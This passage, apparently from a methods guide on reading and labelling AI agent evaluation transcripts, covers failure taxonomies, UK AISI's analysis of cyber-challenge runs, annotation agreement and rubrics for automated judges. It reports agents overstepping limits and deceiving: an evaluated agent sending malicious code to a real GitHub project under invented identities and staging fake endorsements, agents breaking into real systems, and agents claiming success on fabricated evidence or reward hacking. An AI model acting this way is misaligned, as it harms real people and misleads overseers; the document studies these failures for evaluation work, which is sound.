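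Cemri et al. held three rounds of agreement checks to find out whether different people could apply the modes in the same way, ending with a kappa of 0.88. They then built an automated judge that agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77. It has become common for people to discover and define the failures and then have a model count them.

MAST's list of failures has become outdated faster than the method used to make it. The list came from systems built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and later researchers have found many failures it doesn't cover. Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from public discussions of software on GitHub and 397 from research papers. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from papers had no counterpart in MAST. Much of this gap arises because their collection also includes single agents and broken infrastructure. The percentages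 are also uncertain. When they inspected 50 GitHub failures one by one, they judged that 78% did not fit MAST, compared with 66% by the mapping, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. They also say that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different parties and keep their own private information. Some of the failures it describes have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the capability it needs. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise in this setting because the agents don't share a process. Reusing an existing taxonomy saves time, but someone still has to read runs from the new system without relying on that taxonomy.

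### Reading 6,390 cyber transcripts

UK AISI has described in detail how it moved from reading transcripts to counting what they contained. It gave nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, ten attempts each at 71 hacking challenges. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. The newest models solved 55% of the challenges at least once. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that such a rate does not show why the other attempts failed, and that some of the reasons may have little to do with ability.

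The staff began by reading failed attempts at ten of the tasks. Two models, labelled B4 and B5, sometimes refused the task or ran into the developer's policy warnings. Three others (A1, B2 and B3) made an attempt and then gave up by declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help or summarising their progress without calling another tool. A4 wavered between approaches and B1 repeated itself.

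They then looked for these features in the whole collection, starting with the length of the transcripts. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, but 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of an apology for not complying, so their length was not a sign of persistence. B4 typically entered the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

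Reading the trajectories had also suggested that models wrote long messages as they gave up. The median message from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. AISI plotted message lengths and tool calls for ten tasks that no model had solved, and the long messages coincided with gaps in tool use.

Finally, AISI searched for set phrases and had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". Checking one message at a time was more reliable than checking whole transcripts. Each such check cost about £30 for 90 transcripts. B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages.

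The phrase search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%, yet the GPT-4.1 checks flagged hardly any of B5's messages. Both results can be right, because the phrase search counted transcripts with at least one match, while the GPT-4.1 checks measured the share of messages flagged on a small set of tasks. Phrase searches can also miss refusals that are worded differently, as happened when Dubois and colleagues searched a similar set of runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

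AISI used GPT-4.1 to look only for statements its staff had chosen, most of them based on what they had read. The first sample they read contained only failed attempts, so it was unlikely to reveal undeserved successes. AISI did check for transcripts so short that the model must have guessed the answer, and found none. It also acknowledges that its readers had no strict protocol for what to record, and that it only spot-checked the GPT-4.1 results.

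### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a new failure whose first sign came from security monitoring, not from the transcripts. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

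The agent was supposed to attack a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access to download tools. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistaken the GitHub project for part of the challenge. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and used a second account to endorse its own code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent planned to delay the second account's reply to make it look independent.

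AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

The scanning mattered because there were so many messages. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the runs contained more than 212,000. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 590 hours to read them. The incident report presents the scanning and the reading as one review, so it doesn't show which of them led to particular discoveries.

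Some of the conclusions nevertheless seem to have come from people who knew the evaluation. Internet use was allowed, so somebody had to decide which uses went beyond the test. Somebody also had to connect events across runs, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that agents in later runs found and used. In a single transcript, that might look like an agent finding helpful files. The investigators also discovered that a mistake in some prompts had led agents to believe the challenge had no solution within its intended limits. They did not treat this as a full explanation, because agents had also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

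Even after experts read the trajectory, AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. At one point, a smaller model that summarizes Mythos 5's reasoning seemed to refuse to continue, saying it would not assist with social engineering. AISI took this as support for interpreting the agent's reasoning as deceptive.

Once AISI had a description of the behaviour, it could look for it elsewhere, and The Record reports that AISI has begun scanning about 40,000 past evaluation runs for anything similar. However, the behaviour was first detected by chance. The agents had been acting this way since 25 July, and a general security monitor raised the first alert three days later because one agent happened to use Tor.

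### How far machines can do the discovering

The simplest way to let a model discover something is to give it an "other" category. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the reasons agents gave just before ending a task early. Two authors read 100 of these explanations and agreed on seven categories. Gemini 3.0 Flash then sorted all 14,025 explanations and could propose a new label if none of the seven applied. It set aside 245, or 1.7%, as novel or ambiguous. The authors checked 200 of its decisions, including 25 of those it had set aside, and agreement was high (kappa = 0.83). They left the 245 out of their aggregate results, which is defensible when counting known categories, but those explanations are the first place to look for an eighth.

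Other systems have models write the notes and group them. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a model summarises each run, then a model looks for recurring patterns in shuffled batches of summaries from different software environments. A final pass checks every run against 15 patterns. Agents abandoned the graphical interface for other tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. This doesn't show that switching tools causes failure, since an agent may switch because it is already stuck. A person would have to read some of the runs to find out.

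Automatic grouping can also rely on the wrong similarity. *Hodoscope* (2026) found that raw descriptions of actions could cluster by software project instead of by what the agent was trying to do. It used a model to rewrite each action in general terms, with instructions tuned on pairs of actions that people had identified as having the same purpose. *Taxi* (2026) can assign steps to clusters without calling a model, by using text patterns or numerical representations of the text. This makes it practical to cover very large collections, but somebody still has to work out what is wrong with the steps in a cluster before it can be called a failure mode.

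There is also direct evidence that models can reproduce much of what experts find. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compared AutoTraceGT, a system that does the coding itself, with categories that experts had drawn from about 500 trajectories on each of three benchmarks. AutoTraceGT covered at least 70% of the experts' failure modes on every benchmark and 90.9% on the best one. It also produced categories that the experts didn't have. Some of these may be real failures that the experts overlooked and others may be useless, but a coverage score doesn't distinguish between them.

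*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports a similar result for AdaMAST, which generates a taxonomy from a system's trajectories. A panel of four models applied its categories to 117 trajectories that four software engineers had already labelled, and agreed with the engineers on broad areas of failure with a kappa of 0.725. Together with the AutoTraceGT results, this suggests that models can now draft a list of common failures, and that experts' time is better spent on what the draft leaves out.

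Automated search differs from reading for unlisted failures because somebody has already described what to look for. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, plan to run a judge agent over every passing attempt in a submission to detect cheating. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the organisers ask the community to report cheating that their checks have missed.

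Even a search for a known problem can miss cases. After Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched its past runs for similar incidents. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the first search covered 141,006 runs but left out some transcripts, and a fourth incident emerged only while staff were assembling material for METR's outside review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter for internet addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reread. Anthropic reports that the wider scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

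### Signs of a bad category

Two categories overlap if readers can't decide between them even when they agree about what happened. When Li and colleagues first tried out their categories, agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries were ambiguous. The pairs of categories that people confuse show where a definition needs a boundary rule, or whether the two should merge. A run that contains several failures is not a case of overlap. The billing agent left a library behind and also gave a false account, so both labels are correct.

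Another bad sign is a category that only its author can apply. The author remembers the runs behind it and fills in whatever the definition leaves out. The author can test for this by giving the written definition to someone who took no part in the discussions, along with runs that neither of them has labelled. In Li and colleagues' final check, two people working independently reached a kappa of 0.65 on the type of failure in 150 GitHub cases. Their agreement was far better than in the pilot, but they still often differed, with 65 types to choose from. Agreement between the author and a model is weaker evidence, because the author may have adjusted the model's instructions until it gave the expected answers.

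Readers can also mistake an oddity for a pattern. AISI's staff had a hunch that model A1 used unusually emotional language, and one of its messages began "My dearest friend". They checked and found emotional or idiomatic language in about 30% of its messages, so the pattern was real, though harmless. AISI says it ran the check for fun. To avoid mistaking oddities for patterns, Li and colleagues add a type of failure only when several GitHub records show the same mechanism.

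That rule suits a taxonomy of everyday faults, but using it to decide what to report would be dangerous. The attack on the open-source project came mainly from one agent in one run, and a reader who waited for more examples would have discarded the most important finding in the set. Readers should record a single serious event as an incident and search for others like it, even if nobody yet knows how often it happens.

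## Labelling the difficult trajectories

Once evaluators have a list of failure modes, annotators can use it to label particular runs. Some runs take a minute to label, such as one in which the agent hits a missing file and gives up. Others take hours, and competent annotators still label them differently.

### What makes a run hard to label

One difficulty is length. Annotating a run on SWE-bench, the bug-repair benchmark, takes about two hours, according to *Counsel*. Models also do worse on long runs. When *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested existing methods that use models to find the step that caused a failure, their accuracy fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones.

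The evidence may also appear late. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, so an annotator has to read that far to learn that step 2 went wrong.

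The transcript does not always contain the evidence needed to judge a run. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent asks a tool to look for anomalies in a cooling machine's water flow and gets an empty reply. Another agent then tells the user that there were anomalies. An annotator can see that the answer had no basis, but only the sensor data could show whether it was wrong. If there were anomalies, the run would pass a check of the final answer. Badave and colleagues found it particularly hard to evaluate runs like this, in which an agent uses an unsuitable tool partway through and happens to reach the right result.

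Agents also repair many of their own mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so annotators need a rule for which errors count. *TrajAudit* (2026) has them mark a step only if the agent has settled on a wrong direction, not while it is still exploring several hypotheses. This avoids penalising sensible exploration, though the annotator still has to judge when the agent settled.

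Finally, a failure can have several plausible causes. In another of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the agent tried to create a folder using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The machine returned an error message that `sudo` was not found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues classify this as a "false premise", meaning the agent acted on an unverified assumption. But their list also includes "output misreading", which covers misinterpreting an error message and seems to fit about as well.

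### Whether, how and where a run failed

Annotators usually find it easiest to say whether a run failed, harder to say how, and hardest to say at which step. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, two people independently labelled 30% of the runs from three agents. In 89% to 99% of cases, they agreed on whether the agent had completed the task, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. In *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether agents had behaved safely, using criteria written for each case, and agreed on 210 of 216 runs. Im's annotators, who applied a general company policy, agreed far less often, which suggests that specific criteria help.

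The cause of a failure is more open to interpretation, as the `sudo` run shows. The step at fault is even harder to identify, partly because "where it failed" can mean several things. Zhao and colleagues therefore mark three points in each failed run. In the website run, they are as follows.

| Point | Meaning | Step in the website run |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determines the eventual failure | 2: the agent assumes it is in the right folder |
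| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never recovers | 6: it starts building and does not revisit the assumption |
| First visible sign | The first outward evidence of the error | 23: an error message appears |

Across the 1,184 failed runs, the median positions of the three possible failure points were steps 7, 12 and about 16. An annotator told only to "mark where it failed" could justify marking any of the three.

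Other studies add rules for particular cases. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that search for information, has a rule for when a tool returns misleading evidence. Annotators mark the agent's request if it was wrong, and otherwise mark the first step at which the agent misused the reply. They also record a range of acceptable steps around the critical one. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators start from the final symptom, work backwards to the earliest mistake that caused it, and write down what the agent should have done instead. Writing down the correct action is a useful check, because an annotator who can't describe a better action may have marked the wrong step.

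### Who should read, and how many

A domain expert can tell whether the agent diagnosed a problem correctly, but an agent specialist may be quicker to suspect that the agent never did what it reports. This suspicion is often justified, since agents in 26% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs claimed success on fabricated evidence. For coding runs, one person can often supply both kinds of knowledge. Two software developers who had used coding agents annotated runs for *TrajAudit*, and a third person with long experience of building such agents settled their disputes. An expert in industrial cooling systems is less likely to know agents well, so it makes more sense to pair them with an agent specialist.

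How many people read each run depends largely on how long reading takes. *Counsel*'s annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-analysis run. At those rates, reading all 225 runs once takes about 82 hours, and having three people read each one takes about 245. The three annotators all labelled the same 15 runs and then divided up the rest, with a senior annotator reviewing their decisions from time to time. On the shared runs they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two graders. This is reassuring, but 15 runs is a small sample, and agreement on them can't reveal mistakes in runs that only one person read.

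One reading is often enough for a rough failure rate, because a few careless errors in either direction will barely change it. A trajectory should get at least two readings if its label will be used to test a judge, since a wrong label counts against a judge that was right. Disagreement between people also limits how precisely a judge can be measured. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* double-labels 30%, which is a reasonable compromise.

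### Labelling blind or from a draft

Zhao and colleagues had 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps and judged it too expensive to label them entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. For each failed run, two people from a team of four then independently read the whole trajectory, checked the evidence and decided on the labels. They resolved disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels and was 0.83 for the cause of the failure. For the three points in the table above, weighted kappa was at least 0.94. This measure counts a disagreement between steps 7 and 8 as smaller than one between steps 7 and 30.

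Badave and colleagues audited 225 runs in which several agents handled industrial maintenance tasks. They were looking for hallucinations, a term they use broadly to cover invented facts, skipped steps and agents acting outside their role. A language model judged every run, and people reviewed the same runs. The main text says the reviewers had no access to the judge's output. But according to the appendix, the file for each run included the judge's verdict, and reviewers were told to ignore it at first. That is a much weaker safeguard against the judge influencing the reviewers, because a reviewer who glances at the verdict can't forget it.

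The audit's kappa of 0.456 compares the judge with the human reviewers, whereas Zhao and colleagues' much higher figures compare two people who had seen the same draft. The gap therefore doesn't show that blind labelling reduces agreement between people. Badave and colleagues attribute the lowest kappas, such as 0.176 for "referential" hallucinations, to real ambiguity among annotators, but comparing a judge with people can't establish this, since a weak judge would produce the same result. The judge's prompt also defines a referential hallucination as a reference to something that does not exist, while the paper's taxonomy defines it as a reference to something absent from the earlier steps.

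Better evidence on drafts comes from outside agent evaluation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw a language model's suggestions and others worked unaided. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the assisted labels were used as the reference, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. On the main set of excerpts, people with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per item, compared with 54 seconds for those without, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Crowdworkers interpreting conversations may be easier to sway than engineers checking commands, so the effect on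 Zhao and colleagues' annotators could well be smaller.

Drafting labels with a model can inflate agreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators choose among five equally common causes and, working alone, agree on 60 of 100 runs. They would agree on 20 by chance, so their kappa is 0.50. Then suppose a model drafts a cause for every run, and both annotators accept the draft without much thought on 50 of them. If they agree at their usual rate on the other 50, they agree on 80 runs and their kappa rises to 0.75, though neither understands the runs any better. If the same model later serves as the judge, it will probably match the labels on those 50 runs, including any it got wrong.

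High agreement between annotators who have seen a draft may still be genuine. A good draft could direct both to the silent failure at step 2, which each might have missed alone. But careless acceptance of the draft could produce the same agreement figures. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling short texts in several languages, showed annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. This kept the first judgment independent, and the model's answers still revealed some examples that people had overlooked. A team that can't make two passes over every run can label a random subset without drafts and compare the results with the draft-assisted labels. It can also plant some deliberately wrong drafts and count how many the annotators correct.

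### Checking what a model has written

Sometimes people have to evaluate the model's own output. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set for measuring how well models detect cheating by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote synthetic runs with and without cheating, and automated checks made a first selection. Three software engineers who use coding agents daily then independently judged how realistic each run was, whether it contained cheating and, if so, what type.

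The engineers accepted about 81% of the samples. They rejected more in subjective categories such as "complexity gaming", where an agent manipulates its solution to meet a threshold for complexity. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.776 on whether a run contained cheating and 0.820 on the type of cheating. The type is usually harder to agree on, but it may have been easier here because the model wrote each cheating run to illustrate particular types. The 517 runs in the final set are also probably clearer than real ones, because Deshpande and colleagues removed the samples that the engineers had rejected, whereas evaluators still have to label real runs that are confusing.

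In *Counsel*, annotators grade a judge's critiques, each of which flags a step and explains what is wrong with it. Of 1,131 critiques, the annotators labelled 555 (49%) "spot on", 289 (26%) correct about the location but poorly reasoned, and 287 (25%) as something the judge should not have flagged. A test that compared only locations would also have counted the 289 poorly reasoned critiques as correct, although a developer who trusted their explanations might fix the wrong thing.

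Grading critiques is easier than searching a whole run for errors, but it can't reveal what the judges missed. *Counsel*'s annotators read only runs with at least one flag and graded only the flagged steps. They also saw the critique before forming their own view, so a persuasive explanation could have influenced them. The annotators could read the whole run, while the judge saw only the steps up to the one it was assessing, so a critique that was reasonable when the judge made it could look wrong in hindsight.

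### Measuring where a run was lost

All the step labels so far rest on somebody's reading of the transcript. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared such labels with a measurement of the agent's chance of success. They took failed runs by a coding agent on tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. For a chosen step, they rebuilt the state of the computer by executing the recorded commands again, and discarded the run if the results differed from the record. They then let the agent continue from that point many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This gives an estimate of

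$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, and the agent has only the steps that remained in the original run. The loss at a step is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

and the decisive step is the one with the largest loss. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in none of 32 from just after it. At that step it had run an ordinary file search and turned its attention to the wrong part of the code.

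Testing every step this way would take a great deal of compute, so Shen and colleagues began with eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50, and at every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell sharply between two of these points, they tested steps in between to locate the drop. They then raised the number of continuations on either side of the largest drop to 32. Even so, each run needed 331 continuations on average.

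Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a background in software engineering each labelled 40 runs, of which 30 had failed and 10 had succeeded, without knowing the outcomes. They read the same pages and marked the first mistake, if they found one. Four OpenAI models did the same for 47 failed runs and those 10 successful ones. The table compares their labels with the measured drop.

| | Human | Claude Opus 5.5 | Four OpenAI models combined |
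|---|---|---|---|
| "No mistake" on a failed run | 7 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 26 of 188 |
| Mistake marked in a successful run | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 23 of 40 |
| Label before the largest drop | 3 | 3 | 67 |
| Label at the largest drop | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Label after the largest drop | 18 | 15 | 88 |

Only two of the human's 23 labels coincided with the largest drop in the agent's chance of success. Ten came after the point where Shen and colleagues could be 95% confident that this chance was below 15%. The human and Claude gave the same answer on 15 of the 30 failed runs, apparently including those where neither found a mistake.

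These results don't show that the human read badly. The instructions were to mark the first mistake, which may be real without lowering the agent's chance of success much. The measurement also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it continues from an earlier point, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and won't fall when it happens. Thirty of the 47 failures were also gradual, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The human labels also come from only one person, who read 30 failed runs.

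The labels were somewhat informative. Steps within one step of the human's label accounted for 14% of the agent's total loss on average, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. But whether a label is good enough depends on its use. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the agent at the best measured point would raise its success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps chosen by the four OpenAI models would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. A rough diagnosis may be more useful as advice than as a restart point. *TRAJDEBUG*'s method finds the exact step about a third of the time, but when an agent retried its failed airline tasks with the method's feedback, its success rate rose from 78% to 90%. Some of that gain probably came from having a second attempt, and feedback from a basic self-review raised the rate to 84%.

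A human step label is therefore better treated as one informed reading than as the truth. Recording a range of steps and a reason makes the label more useful, and evaluators can check whether their conclusions depend on whose label they use. For 294 runs with more than one human label, *LongRCA Bench* (2026) repeatedly picked one person's label per run at random and scored six methods for finding the root cause against those labels. The same method matched the exact step most often in every draw, usually by 3.1 to 8.8 percentage points, so the labels were good enough to identify the best method even though people disagreed about individual steps.

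### Settling a disagreement

A majority vote is quick and keeps the annotators' judgments independent, but it works best with a few fixed options. If three annotators mark steps 12, 14 and 31, there is no majority. Even when there is one, it may outvote the only person who noticed the crucial line. In a discussion, that person can point to the line, but a confident or senior colleague can also talk the others out of a correct answer. A third reader, as in *TrajAudit*, decides when two people can't agree, and will be less open to pressure if they read the run before hearing the arguments.

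Some teams leave disputed runs out. Chen and colleagues excluded the six runs on which their annotators disagreed and found that the judge matched the human verdict on 202 of the other 210, or 96.2%. Counting the judge as wrong on all six would give 93.5%, so excluding them made little difference. With more disputes, excluding them could make a judge look much better on difficult runs than it is. However a team handles disputes, it should keep the original labels and calculate agreement between annotators from them, as *LongRCA Bench* does, because the labels will always match once the annotators have settled every dispute.

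Before settling a disagreement, it helps to know what kind it is. In an invented example, a company has charged 40 customers twice and asks an agent to refund them. Refunds above \$200 need a manager's approval. At step 6, the agent searches only the dollar accounts and finds 37 of those affected. A manager approves the one refund above \$200 at step 14, and the agent pays all 37 at step 15. At step 22, the agent notices that it has made 37 payments instead of 40, guesses that the other accounts have closed, and moves on. In its closing message, it reports the 37 refunds and says that three customers still need attention.

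A payments expert and an agent specialist label the run separately. The payments expert calls it a failure, reports an unapproved refund and says it went wrong at step 6. The agent specialist calls it an acceptable partial result, reports no unapproved refund and says it went wrong at step 22.

The specialist and the payments expert start by showing each other the evidence for their labels. The specialist points to the approval at step 14, which the payments expert had missed, and the payments expert withdraws the complaint. This was a reading error, so they correct the label and leave the instructions unchanged. People can also change a label merely to give way to a colleague, so whoever changes one should name the step that changed their mind.

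Rereading the run doesn't help the two labellers choose between steps 6 and 22, because they already agree on what happened at both. They disagree because their instructions say only to mark "where the run went wrong". When they try the wording "the earliest error that led to the shortfall", both choose step 6. With "the step at which the agent had evidence of the error and did not act on it", both choose step 22. The team should adopt one wording or record both steps, and then recheck the runs it labelled under the old instructions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) handles a similar difference when it compares its labels for the origin of a failure with other people's labels for the decisive step. An origin at or before the decisive step is compatible with both definitions, so only a later origin counts as a real disagreement.

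The two experts still disagree about whether the run failed because they want different rules. It failed if every customer must receive a refund, but the result is acceptable if the agent may hand over what it can't finish, provided it says so. The experts agree on the verdict under each rule. The payments expert is concerned about the three customers who still haven't been refunded, while the specialist wants to reward an agent for admitting that its work is incomplete. A third annotator's vote would only add another preference, so the person responsible for the evaluation has to choose the rule.

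## Writing expert judgement into a rubric for the judge

The payments expert and the agent specialist could clear up much of their disagreement by talking. An automated judge has no access to that discussion, so somebody has to write the experts' rulings and labels into a rubric that the judge can apply to new runs.

### From a ruling to a criterion

One ruling was that the billing agent's leftover library counts as a side effect. A first draft of the criterion might be "The agent left the environment in good order." One judge could then fail a run for a stray log file while another passed it, and both would have followed the rubric. The table compares this draft with a more usable version.

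| | Vague criterion | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent leave the environment in good order? | When the run ended, was there a change outside the refund code that the repair did not need? |
| Definition | None | A change is anything the agent installed, upgraded, edited, deleted or left running. The repair needs it if the corrected code would not work without it. |
| Clear positive | None | The agent upgrades the currency library, sees no effect and leaves the new version installed. |
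| Near miss | None | The agent upgrades the library because the corrected code uses a function that the old version lacks. |
| Evidence to cite | None | The step that made the change, and the latest step or file that shows it still in place |
| Other answers | None | "Cannot tell" if the record does not show the final state; "other", with a description, for a different kind of side effect |

The rewritten question covers one thing that a grader can point to. If it also covered whether the agent had reported its changes, a judge would have no correct answer for an agent that reported them but left them in place. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly had annotators write rubrics for chatbot answers with two to ten yes/no items, each containing one requirement. Anthropic suggests giving each dimension of a task to a separate judge. That costs more, but it keeps a judge's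 opinion of the agent's code from affecting the verdict on the agent's honesty.

A near-miss example is often more useful than a clear positive one because it shows where the category ends. Disputed labels are a good source of near misses, since competent people have already disagreed about them. Before using a criterion, the rubric writer can apply Anthropic's test for a good task and ask whether two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict.

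Dubois and colleagues ask the judge to cite evidence because judges sometimes report content clearly not in the transcript. They also recommend that the judge explain its reasoning before it gives a grade. The option "Cannot tell" is for missing evidence and discourages the judge from inventing an answer, while "Other" is for clear evidence of something the rubric doesn't cover.

Dubois and colleagues say that the rubric should contain anything that affects what counts as a failure, while the judge's prompt should cover only procedure and format. Suppose a team tells the judge in its prompt to ignore log files but leaves this out of the annotators' rubric. Every leftover log file will then look like an error by the judge, even though the judge followed its prompt.

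A judge can also misapply a good rubric. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement, then chose that answer for its better explanation. A rubric should therefore state which criteria are decisive and how to combine the rest.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a predictor given only the rubric's wording, without the answer, could guess judges' verdicts better than chance. Part of the reason may be that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would be harmless, but a judge may also be responding to the wording more than to the answer. Evaluators can check for this by reversing a criterion's meaning on a few runs whose correct verdict is obvious and seeing whether the judge's verdict reverses too.

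### Why grading changes the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their criteria as they grade. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool for checking a language model's output, and observed the drift in developers using it.

In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, either as short programs or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen runs the candidates on these outputs and measures how many bad outputs each one catches and how many good ones it wrongly fails. It keeps the best candidate for each criterion and shows the developer how well the checks match the grades.

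Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Most used the supplied task, in which GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Two practitioners graded some outputs before looking at any criteria, and the other seven started with criteria.

Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria while grading. Some wanted to add criteria for new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most were. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether the ban on hashtags covered that. Two practitioners received the same program for this criterion, a search for the # character, but it worked only for the one who wanted "Nike" listed without the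 symbol. The other wanted "Nike" left out entirely.

The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to see the outputs to learn which distinctions the criteria should make. Few people would think to write a rule about hashtags missing the # symbol before seeing one. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, and they compare the process to how courts keep refining standards as new cases arrive. The study was small and short, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not whether it would eventually stop.

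When a rubric drifts from requiring "all proper nouns" to "most", the change may correct an unreasonable rule, or it may excuse a mistake that a weak model makes often. To tell which, the grader can ask whether they would make the same change if the next model met the original rule easily. After any change, the grader needs to go back over earlier runs. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. The judge learns from labels like these a standard that the expert no longer holds.

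Later work has looked for drift over longer periods. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves and fitted an automated evaluator to the first wave's ratings. It used the change in a control idea's rating to distinguish improvement in the ideas from a change in standards. If the control's rating rises by half a point, a half-point rise for the new ideas is not evidence that they are better. Agent evaluators can make the same check by including a few previously graded runs in each new batch.

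In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators drifted over three rounds, merging separate criteria into a few broad impressions and relying on surface cues such as an answer's length and number of references. This kind of drift makes judgements less precise, and a written definition with examples may help limit it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the more useful kind of drift. Its tool, Attune, derives scoring rules by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from the rest.

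### The AutoResearch judge

The August 2026 study *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* started with expert reading and produced a working judge. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted 100 research tasks, from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report. Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and grouped the failures into 45 patterns. One is circular validation, in which an agent tests a method on data it generated itself.

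Three experts then independently labelled 50 of the 800 runs against the full list. After each round they added, merged or clarified patterns. By the fifth round, their kappa had reached 0.85.

The team also wrote nine rules for the judge, based on runs that had been misjudged earlier in the project.

| Rule for the judge | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Assess the final version of the code | Blaming the agent for a draft it discarded |
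| Check that numbers are plausible, and rerun only cheap, doubtful calculations | Missing a unit error, or wasting time on full reruns |
| Give credit for real strengths | Treating an honest null result as a failure |
| Record any retraction | Hiding a mistaken finding |
| Assess each run on its own terms | Repeating a conclusion drawn from other runs |
| Check whether the agent had read the source paper | Crediting a copied answer as an independent result |
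| Check whether the agent searched enough | Accepting "no data" from an agent that hardly looked |
| Look for each citation in the search log | Crediting invented references |
| Give no credit for naming a flaw without fixing it | Mistaking a candid self-review for a repair |

The judge was Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run code but had no internet access. It received the task, the execution log, the agent's final files and, where available, the scoring program's source code and the correct answers. Some logs exceeded four million characters, so it also had a tool for searching them.

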